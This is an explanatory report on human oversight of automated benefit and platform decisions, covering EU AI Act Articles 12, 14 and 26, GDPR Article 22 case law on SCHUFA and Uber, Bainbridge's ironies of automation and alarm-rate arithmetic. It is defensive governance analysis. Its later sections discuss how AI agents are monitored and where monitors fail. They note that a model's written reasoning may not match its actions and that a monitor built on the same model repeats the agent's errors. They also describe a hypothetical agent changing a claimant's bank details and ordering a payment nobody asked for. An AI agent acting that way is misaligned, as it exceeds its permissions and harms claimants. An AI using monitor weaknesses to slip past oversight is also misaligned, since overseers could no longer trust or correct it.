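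In the meantime, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding but unusually concrete guide to Article 14. One of its two invented examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive, which closely resembles the system the benefits agency used in its first year. AESIA wants an official to validate each amount, because the decision has serious effects and isn't urgent. It recommends this arrangement for high-risk uses generally and advises against one in which officials can only reverse decisions afterwards. The benefits agency's second-year system would therefore go against AESIA's advice, although Article 14 doesn't prohibit it.

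AESIA concedes that case-by-case approval is often impossible at high volumes, yet it still recommends it for high-risk uses with many decisions. A benefits agency may need fewer extra staff for this than expected. Reviewing 40,000 claims a year for ten minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four full-time posts. Cutting each review to 90 seconds would reduce the total to 1,000 hours and save just over three posts, but officials would not have time to read the claims.

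The guide also proposes that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an amount of aid that doesn't fit the family's income. The deployer then observes whether officials notice the errors. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, since a planted error in a real case could harm somebody. This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the test, because officials who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. The guide also sets no pass mark, so an agency whose officials missed half the errors would have to decide for itself whether that was acceptable.

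Another recommendation is for the system to record both what it proposed and what the official finally did. An auditor could then calculate how often officials depart from the proposals. A rate close to zero would be a reason to check whether officials are signing without reading, though it might also mean that the system's proposals are good.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lets the deployer choose between human approval beforehand and review afterwards, with the provider supplying the technical means for either. This fits awkwardly with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider to match the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy before selling it. A careful provider would have to state in its instructions which arrangement the system is designed for.

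### Enabling oversight or achieving it

Article 14 can be read as requiring very little. The provider must ensure that overseers "are enabled" to do five things, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Oversight "shall aim" to reduce risk. Neither phrase requires anyone to succeed. On this reading, a provider that supplies a clear screen, an override button and a training course has complied, even if officials go on to approve every wrongful refusal.

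The reply starts from paragraph 1 of Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". The five abilities in paragraph 4 are there "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs, so they are means to effective oversight and can't replace it. The Act's rule on AI literacy, meaning staff's general knowledge of AI, adds modest support. When the EU rewrote that rule in July 2026, it added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Article 14 contains no such disclaimer, which matters because the literacy rule shows that legislators can explicitly exclude a duty to achieve a particular result. The support is only modest because the EU wrote the two provisions two years apart.

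The reply is more convincing about what the provider must do than about what happens in each case. The text requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, much as a rule might require that a car's brakes be able to stop it within a certain distance. The brake rule doesn't guarantee that every driver will brake in time, but a manufacturer can't satisfy it just by fitting a brake pedal if the brakes don't work.

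A regulator could test the capability of an oversight arrangement in much the same way. Suppose the provider gives trained officials 200 claims containing 20 planted errors, allows ten minutes per claim, and the officials find only three of the errors. People then cannot effectively oversee this system, whatever controls it has, and the provider has failed. If they find 17, the design is probably sound. If the agency then cuts the time to 90 seconds per claim and its officials find only three, the agency has failed, because it hasn't given them the support they need.

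Article 14 therefore sets a standard for results, but it applies to the arrangement as a whole and not to each decision. The main weakness is that neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how many errors are too many. The final prEN 18229-1 might provide a threshold or at least a method of testing, and the Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles. Without either, a regulator who thinks three errors caught out of 20 is too few will have to persuade a court.

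### South Korea, the United States and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also requires human oversight for a list of sensitive uses it calls "high-impact", including decisions on eligibility for public services. A business that offers high-impact AI must provide for people to manage and supervise it, and must also manage risks, explain results and keep records. The Act doesn't list what these people must be able to do. It places the duty on those who develop AI or offer products and services based on it, and treats an organisation that only receives such a product as a user. An agency that bought its system might therefore have fewer duties than it would under Article 26.

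The Korean penalties are small as well. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, and a business that neglects supervision can be fined only after it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21 binds federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued it in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and, much like the European Commission's draft, it applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices. They must test the system before use, monitor it, train its operators, offer affected people a way to appeal, and ensure human oversight "suitable" for the use. Where practicable,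 the system must also have a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

Under the memorandum, an agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, which is, on paper, a tougher sanction than a fine. However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example because it would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer can therefore prevent a shutdown that they would otherwise have to explain to colleagues, though the agency must report the waiver to the budget office.

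Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has governed federal departments since 2019, is the most specific about when a person must decide. A department fills out a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for brief and reversible effects, to Level IV, for irreversible and perpetual ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV people must intervene at specific points in the process and a human must make the final decision. The agency's second-year system would therefore be lawful at Level II but not at Level III.

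The scoring has a weakness, because the ability to override a system can help remove the requirement for an official to decide, even if officials never use it. A department with good enough safeguards can deduct 15 per cent from its impact score, and the ability of humans to override the system counts as one of the safeguards in the questionnaire. A system that scored 55 per cent of the maximum, just inside Level III, could therefore drop to Level II, where no human has to take part in the decision.

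Even at Level III, the directive requires a human to make the final decision but sets no minimum for how much of the file she must consider. An official who signs without reading the file has still formally made the decision, which would make this practice hard to address under the directive.

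## What makes human involvement meaningful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, and regulators and courts have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. An official's signature on a refusal she has not read may not be enough. These rules already apply, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

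Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. The organisation must then safeguard the person's rights, for example by letting them obtain human intervention. The benefits agency's second-year system, which decides claims alone, would probably need a law that authorises it, because consent is a poor basis when the person giving it needs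 the money.

For its first-year system, the agency would argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, because an official takes every decision. Guidelines that the European data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 make this harder to argue. According to the summary in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), human involvement must be more than symbolic. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result.

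At the other extreme, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision, according to a passage of the guidelines in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022). Many reviewers fall between these two extremes, such as an official who reads every file but almost always follows the recommendation.

### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

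In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a decision made in two stages. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of his score wanted SCHUFA to tell him how it had calculated the score and to erase data about him, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*.

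SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and made no decision itself, and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected this argument. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody seriously disputed that a computer produced the score or that a refusal of credit was significant. The difficulty was whether a score is a decision. The court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused credit in almost all cases where the score was poor. It also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading, under which only the lender makes a decision,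 would leave a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

The ruling does not depend on who formally made the decision, so two organisations cannot easily avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. If the benefits agency bought scores from an outside company and refused nearly everyone below a threshold, the company might be making automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling concerned credit scores and contracts, so applying it to benefits relies on a close analogy.

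"Draws strongly" is an imprecise test. A lender that refuses 95 per cent of applicants with poor scores may be applying a cut-off mechanically, or it may be reading each application and finding that the score was right. To tell which, a court would need to know how the lender treats applicants whose scores are poor but whose other documents are good. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Court of Justice left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role and, if so, whether an exception applied.

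### Uber's review team

In the SCHUFA case, the person was outside the company that made the score, whereas Uber claimed that its own staff checked its software's findings. Four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's account that software called ERAF searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond what the software provided.

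On paper this would satisfy the European guidelines, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted it in March 2021. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain that the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its team. A few weeks earlier, the same court had ruled the other way about other Uber drivers, in a case that Uber did not defend. Each ruling relied on one side's unchallenged account, so little can be learned from either about what the reviewers did.

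On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the March ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The court considered the reviews not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted from the judgment by Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber could not give examples or numbers of drivers whom its risk team in Kraków had contacted after an initial block before deciding whether to close the account.

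The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated, and he did not dispute, that its staff had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found this enough to make human intervention plausible. This evidence is fairly thin, because an interviewer may have no power to change the decision. The interview shows that somebody had access to the driver's reasons, but not that those reasons could have affected the outcome.

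A protocol that tells officials to consider the whole file would be weak evidence of meaningful human involvement if the benefits agency could not produce a single case in which an official had departed from the recommendation. Records of changed decisions and the reasons for them would be far better evidence, as would notes of conversations with claimants.

When a decision counts as human, the person affected can also lose a right to information about how it was made. The appeal court limited the GDPR's right to meaningful information about automated decisions to those that fall under Article 22. For such decisions, a company must disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, and it can't withhold everything by calling it a trade secret. The three drivers were entitled to this information, but the driver who had an interview was not. Uber incurred a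 penalty of 584,000 euros for failing to comply fully, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a person formally makes the decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's data-protection authority adopted in 2020. The objection is a good one because, under the court's reading, an organisation can avoid its duty to explain the software by adding a moderately active reviewer, even if the software still determines most outcomes. The AI Act's right to an explanation will cover part of this gap for high-risk systems once it applies.

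### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, mostly for decisions that it found involved no human. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

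Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected: in 2021 it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

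The two sides disagree about the facts of the permanent removals, but their more interesting disagreement is about the law on temporary suspensions. The authority treats even a temporary block as a significant decision, because the driver suddenly loses his income. If the courts agree, a chance to complain afterwards will not make up for having no person involved beforehand. The benefits agency would then need a law that authorised the practice and protected claimants before it could let its agent stop payments automatically whenever it suspected fraud and rely on an official to review the case the following week.

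A separate lawsuit will test how small a decision can be and still fall under Article 22. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out a claim on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. The foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. In a preliminary estimate it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera, 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. These are one party's figures, and Uber has not yet answered them in court.

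Grab argued that people could be left out of ride matching because little is at stake in a single match, but thousands of matches together can determine a driver's income. The Amsterdam appeal court seems to have accepted something like this cumulative effect in 2023. It limited the right to information about automated decisions to those under Article 22, yet it ordered Uber and its rival Ola to provide information on how they matched rides and set fares.

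### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament thus put the European regulators' idea into statute. It did not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision when they assess whether human involvement was meaningful, and ministers can add detail by regulation.

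The consequences of classifying a decision as solely automated changed more than the definition did. Article 22 bans such decisions unless an exception applies. The British rules generally allow them, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. Disability claims rely on health records, so a British benefits agency deciding them would mostly face the tighter limits.

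The UK Information Commissioner's Office described meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the AI system's recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. They must not just apply the recommendation routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

California's privacy agency completed regulations in 2025 on automated decision-making technology, which they define as software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Software does not meet that definition if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. From January 2027, a business that uses the technology for significant decisions, such as those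 on loans, housing or jobs, must give people notice and information, and in many cases a way to opt out. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits agency.

In September 2026 California added a law against dismissals decided by AI alone. Such a rule protects workers only if the manager does more than approve the AI's decision. Uber could have used its risk team to get around such a rule if a court had checked only whether people were involved.

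### Five conditions for a real review

The legal tests largely agree. All of them require the reviewer to have authority, and under the European, British and Californian texts she should also understand the output and consider more than the output alone. Neither the European guidelines' test nor California's definition mentions time, but a reviewer needs time to analyse a medical file, for example. Independence is also mostly implicit, because a reviewer can change a decision based on her own analysis only if she forms her own view and is free to act on it.

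| Condition | What it means at the benefits agency | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The official sees the evidence behind the recommendation and whatever the claimant sent in | Compare her screen with the full file |
| Time | She can consider that evidence before she signs | Compare the time logged per claim with the time a careful reading takes |
| Competence | She knows disability law and what the system does and doesn't measure | Have her explain several decisions |
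| Authority | She can change the result without special permission | Look for results that officials changed, and whether managers let them stand |
| Independence | She forms her own view and suffers no penalty for disagreeing | Examine targets and staff appraisals |

If one condition is missing, the others can be worthless. A doctor may have the competence and an hour to review each file, but her review cannot change the decision if the software accepts only "confirm". Meeting all five conditions makes a real review possible, but it does not guarantee that the reviewer will catch mistakes. Whether reviewers catch them has to be tested in experiments.

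### Meaningful human control

Data-protection law concerns a person's part in a particular decision. Philosophers have developed a broader idea, "meaningful human control", from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human command. A British campaign group called Article 36 brought the phrase into that debate in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, with no real awareness of the situation, is not in control. That person is in much the same position as the official who signs refusals without reading them.

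The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person has the kind of control that responsibility requires if the process behind her action responds to reasons, and if that process is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions:

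- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** its outcomes can be traced to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

Tracking depends on how the system's decisions would change if the facts were different. The agency could test this with pairs of claims identical except for one fact. Adding a specialist's letter that establishes a disability should turn a refusal into a grant, while changing the claimant's surname should have no effect. If the letter makes no difference, the system isn't tracking a reason that matters, however many people work on each claim.

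The definition does not settle whose reasons are relevant. In a benefits agency, a finance minister may want lower spending, a claimant wants someone to consider her circumstances, and an official may want to clear the backlog. A system that refused as many claims as possible would respond well to the minister's reasons. The law on entitlement settles many of these conflicts, because Parliament has already decided which facts give a person a right to payment. An employer choosing between job applicants has no comparable list of facts.

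Neither condition requires anyone to look at an individual claim. A fully automated system could satisfy both if its designers had built it to respond to the right reasons and a director understood it well enough to answer for it. Article 22 would still restrict that system, which makes sense if human involvement is partly meant to give people a hearing.

The two accounts can also give different answers in the other direction. Michigan's MiDAS system, for example, treated claimants' silence as a sign of fraud, although many had probably not seen its questionnaires. A conscientious reviewer with an hour for each file might have met every legal condition on paper and still never have seen the innocent explanation. The procedure as a whole failed to track the facts because it had missed that explanation before the review began.

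### Three reviewers at the benefits agency

Suppose the agency gives its first-year official ten seconds for each claim. All 40,000 claims would take her about 111 hours a year, or three weeks' work. She may have full authority and years of experience, but she cannot consider the relevant data in that time, so her review fails both the European and California tests. Ten seconds is enough for some claims, such as one from a person plainly below the minimum age, because she only needs to check a date of birth. For the rest, the agency is in effect running the second-year system, even though an official looks at each claim, and it should apply the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

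Tracking then depends almost entirely on the software. If the system leaves out the specialist's letter, the official won't notice the letter. Tracing fails if the agency names the official as the responsible person, because she doesn't know why most of the claims were decided as they were. Tracing might still succeed if it leads to the director who set the ten-second limit and he understands what the system gets wrong at that speed.

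A different official has an hour for every claim but may not depart from the score. She fails the test of authority however carefully she reads, and the agency draws strongly on the score because it determines every outcome. But officials have always had to apply rules they couldn't change, such as an income limit set by law. If she can correct the facts that go into the score, for example by replacing a wrong income figure, she has real influence over claims that depend on those facts, but none over the claim of someone whose condition the score doesn't measure.

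Her case is easier to trace than the one with ten seconds. Someone decided to make the score binding, and if that person understood the score, the outcomes can be traced to them quite directly. Tracking is weaker, because the outcomes respond to the reasons of whoever designed the score but not to anything the designer failed to foresee, even when the official has noticed it and written it in the file.

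The hardest case is one in which an official has time, training and full authority but sees only the claims that the system has rejected. Her refusals pass the legal tests. The arrangement is sensible up to a point, because a wrongful refusal usually harms a claimant more than a wrongful payment does, and the agency has assigned its staff to check for the more harmful error.

However, the system still decides alone on every claim it grants, and Article 22's wording is not limited to unfavourable decisions. If the system awards a claimant 400 euros a month when the law entitles her to 700, she has a serious grievance, but no official will see her claim because it counts as granted. A claimant who is overpaid may have to return money she has already spent. For granted claims, tracking again depends on the software, and tracing depends on whoever decided that grants needed no review.

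The official also lacks information that would help her judge the refusals. If the system rejects people with back pain in one district and accepts them in another, she sees only the rejections, and each may look reasonable by itself. The agency could correct much of this cheaply by also sending her every award that is lower than the claimant applied for and a random sample of full grants. If it mixed these claims with the refusals and hid the system's result until she had recorded her own, it could also measure how often she independently reaches the same decision.

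## Monitoring: what an overseer must be able to see

Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and results to notice when someone needs to intervene. For this to work, the system has to leave a record of what it did, a person or a program has to select the part of that record that the overseer sees, the overseer has to recognise a problem in it, and her warning has to reach someone with the power to act. If the selection includes only refused claims, for example, even the most careful official cannot notice that the system underpays some of the people whose claims it grants.

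### Where the chain breaks

A log can record too little to show what went wrong. Suppose the benefits agency's agent asks a hospital for a claimant's records, gets no reply and refuses the claim for lack of evidence. If the log contains only the decision and the time, an overseer can't tell this refusal from one where the claimant had no evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures arise from confusion about who was supposed to do what, or from how people exercised oversight, and such logs don't capture either.

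*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri writes that six months later, many organisations could show that she did so, but far fewer could show what was on her screen or whether she could still have changed the outcome. A reply adds that nobody can reconstruct these facts later unless they were recorded at the time. These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, but the reply's point seems hard to dispute.

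Agents produce far more records than people can read, so someone must select which ones the overseer sees. IMDA describes this as a particular difficulty of monitoring agents, which take many actions at machine speed. Whoever sets the selection rules also decides what the overseer will never see. For example, if the agency's software raises an alert only after ten failed requests for the same document, it won't flag an agent that gives up after two. Showing the overseer everything wouldn't solve the problem. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that too many flashing red lights confuse an operator.

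An overseer needs to know what is normal to recognise a problem. An official can't tell much from thirty refusals on a Monday morning without knowing whether the usual number is ten or forty.

Finally, a warning can fail to reach anyone who can act on it, as with the team leader who saw refusals double but could not suspend the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, and recommends naming the reviewer, the event that triggers an intervention and the route for escalating problems. For example, the agency might require the duty manager to suspend the agent in any district where refusals rise by half within a week, until someone has read fifty of those refusals.

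### Single outputs, patterns and sequences

An overseer who checks outputs one at a time can find a misread letter or a wrong income figure, but will rarely find errors that are concentrated in one group of claimants.

Someone who watches patterns over many outputs can find such errors, but only by breaking the figures down by group. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 40,000 claimants have a rare illness, and the system gets 20 per cent of their claims wrong but only 1 per cent of everyone else's. That makes 400 errors in the small group and 380 in the large one, and an overall error rate just under 2 per cent. A director who sees only the overall rate could reasonably be satisfied with it.

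Overseers also need to see patterns over time, because a system's performance can drift. If a new application form uses slightly different wording, the refusal rate might rise from 30 to 36 per cent over six months without any week looking unusual. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each output with information about how the system produced it, partly so that people can detect drift and trace the inputs behind unwanted behaviour.

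However, the agency can calculate an error rate only once it knows which decisions were wrong. If it learns this from appeals that take half a year, its figures describe the system as it was six months ago, perhaps before the provider's latest update. Claimants who receive too little may never appeal. The refusal rate is available immediately, but it can rise because the system has become worse or because more people without a valid claim have applied. Rare but severe harm, such as a claimant losing her home after a refusal, also doesn't noticeably change a monthly average.

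A person or an automated system also needs to watch an agent's actions as a sequence. An agent might read a claimant's file, change her bank details and order a payment. It may have permission for each action, but together they should worry the agency if the claimant never asked to change her account. IMDA therefore suggests looking for unusual sequences. It also suggests separately monitoring the user's exchanges with the agent, the agent's use of tools and the model's reasoning, to help locate the source of a failure. Developers report that monitoring the reasoning has limits, since what a model writes may not faithfully explain its actions.

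Looking for unusual sequences of actions does not reveal a mistake that the agent usually makes. If the agent always contacts the hospital once and then refuses the claim, that sequence looks normal. An overseer would find this mistake more easily by reading a few claims in full or by noticing how many refusals cite missing evidence.

### Logging and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications of the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it during use. The logging requirement starts on the same dates as the human oversight requirement.

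For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log must contain. For remote biometric identification, however, the log must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. No similar rule requires a benefits system to log which official approved a refusal. The provider would have to conclude that this information is relevant to monitoring. It surely is relevant if the agency wants to check whether anyone reads the files.

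Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the provider's instructions don't mention differences between groups of claimants, the agency could argue that it had no duty under this provision to look for them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

An agency must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. If appeals against refusals usually last eight months, an agency that kept its logs for only six would delete them while a tribunal still needed them. The duty to keep logs covers only those the agency controls, so an agency whose provider hosts the agent should also secure access to the logs in its contract.

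When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the outer limit is generally 15 days after the deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unnoticed incidents don't start these periods, so a deployer that monitors badly will have less to report, although it may be breaching its separate duty to monitor.

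The two articles do not specify how often a person must look at the logs or how many errors monitoring should find. Both figures depend on how many alarms the staff can handle.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. An alarm that flags 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones will flag 90 of the 100 wrong decisions and 495 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are real. Reviewing all 585 at three minutes each takes about 29 hours, so the organisation needs four people working on alarms full-time.

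The share of real alarms falls quickly as errors become rarer, even if the alarm itself stays as accurate as before:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share that are real | Hours of work a day | Work per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 925 | 450 | 49% | 46 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 29 | 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 25 | 2.8 hours |
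| 0.01% | about 501 | 0.9 | 0.2% | 25 | 28 hours |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows, because nearly all decisions are correct in every row and the alarm flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. When the provider cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the staff still have about 25 hours of work a day, but they go through more than 500 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would then be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

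The organisation can make the alarm less sensitive. If the alarm flagged only 1 per cent of right decisions and caught 80 per cent of wrong ones, then at the original error rate it would go off 179 times, nearly half of them for wrong decisions, and create about nine hours of work. It would also miss 20 wrong decisions a day instead of 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, so a disability benefits office should accept more false alarms than an online shop. OpenAI faced a similar choice with the controls on one of its internal agents. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company deliberately made the first version of the controls conservative and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

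The benefits agency handles only about 160 claims per working day, so the original alarm would go off nine times a day and the reviews would take less than half an hour. But if the agency monitors the individual actions of its third-year agent, and the agent takes 60 recorded steps per claim, there are 9,600 steps a day to monitor, roughly the volume in the example. Three minutes per alarm may also be too short. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 585 alarms take 97.5 hours, or a full working day for thirteen people.

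### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers are as attentive at the five-hundredth alarm as at the first. Without alarms, people do even worse. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, cites vigilance research going back to 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that people cannot watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it.

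This finding applies quite directly to the second-year official, who follows the system's decisions on a screen and rarely needs to step in. It is less clear how far it applies to the first-year official, who opens a new file every few minutes and has to act on each one. Her main risk is automation bias, which researchers study in separate experiments. Managers can't easily solve the attention problem with paperwork. Plants traditionally made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

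Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If the computer applies its rules faster and to more factors than the operator can follow, the operator can't check in real time whether it applied them correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. An agency that bought its system because it didn't trust officials' judgement now relies on that judgement to catch the system's mistakes.

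People also lose skills they don't use. An official who decided claims for ten years can often tell when a medical report doesn't fit the rest of the file. After two years of watching a screen, she will probably be slower to notice, and a successor who has never decided a claim may not notice at all. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

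The more reliable a system is, the less practice its overseer gets. When it fails, she probably faces an unusual situation that requires more skill than ordinary work. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge called perhaps "the final irony". An employer might instead be tempted to cut training because the system rarely needs intervention.

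Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. At the benefits agency, ten officials could each decide two claims a week without seeing the system's result. This would cover 920 claims over 46 weeks, or just over 2 per cent of the total, and would also preserve the staff's ability to process claims by hand when the agent is off. Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Spain's proposal to confine planted errors to test environments largely avoids that problem.

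Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It is plausible that people get worse at both steadying a chemical process and reading medical evidence when they stop doing them. But the two skills may fade at different rates, so the agency would have to test its own staff.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field that studies such problems for treating variation in how people work as a liability. It argues that this variation is an asset, and that few of the field's own solutions would work without it. For example, an official might phone a claimant because something in the claimant's letter seems odd, even though no alarm has sounded and no procedure requires a call. The official could not do this if the agency had reduced the job to answering alarms, because she would never read the letter.

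### Automated monitors and who watches them

People are bad at monitoring systems when little happens, so much of the monitoring has to be automatic. IMDA describes three methods for agents: fixed thresholds, such as an alert whenever an agent attempts unauthorised access; statistical techniques that look for unusual behaviour; and other AI agents that monitor in real time. It also recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. Organisations should protect records of failures from deletion.

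One objection to AI monitors is that they can drift or make mistakes too, so someone has to oversee them. Bainbridge raised a version of this problem in 1983 when she asked who would notice that an alarm system had stopped working properly. Operators probably won't, because they pay little attention to automatic equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.

Moving the problem up a level can still make it smaller if the monitor's task is easier than the agent's. Checking whether a file contains a medical report is much simpler than deciding a disability claim. The agency can also test such a monitor overnight on thousands of old claims with planted errors, without harming any claimant, and a person can judge the monitor by the results without watching it live. The objection is much stronger against a monitor that has to judge whether the agent weighed the medical evidence fairly,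 because that is about as hard as deciding the claim, and the agency has no simple way of knowing the right answer.

A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the organisation with 10,000 decisions a day adds another alarm with the same error rates, and staff review only the decisions that both flag. If the two alarms err independently, both will flag 81 of the 100 wrong decisions and about 25 of the right ones. Staff would have around five hours of work instead of 29, but they would miss nine more errors. If staff instead review anything that either alarm flags, they see 99 of the wrong decisions but need about 53 hours. Two copies of the same model, however, would probably flag nearly the same decisions, so the second would add almost nothing and staff would still have close to 585 alarms to review under either rule. An AI monitor built on the same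 model as the agent has a similar weakness, since it may misread a letter in the same way.

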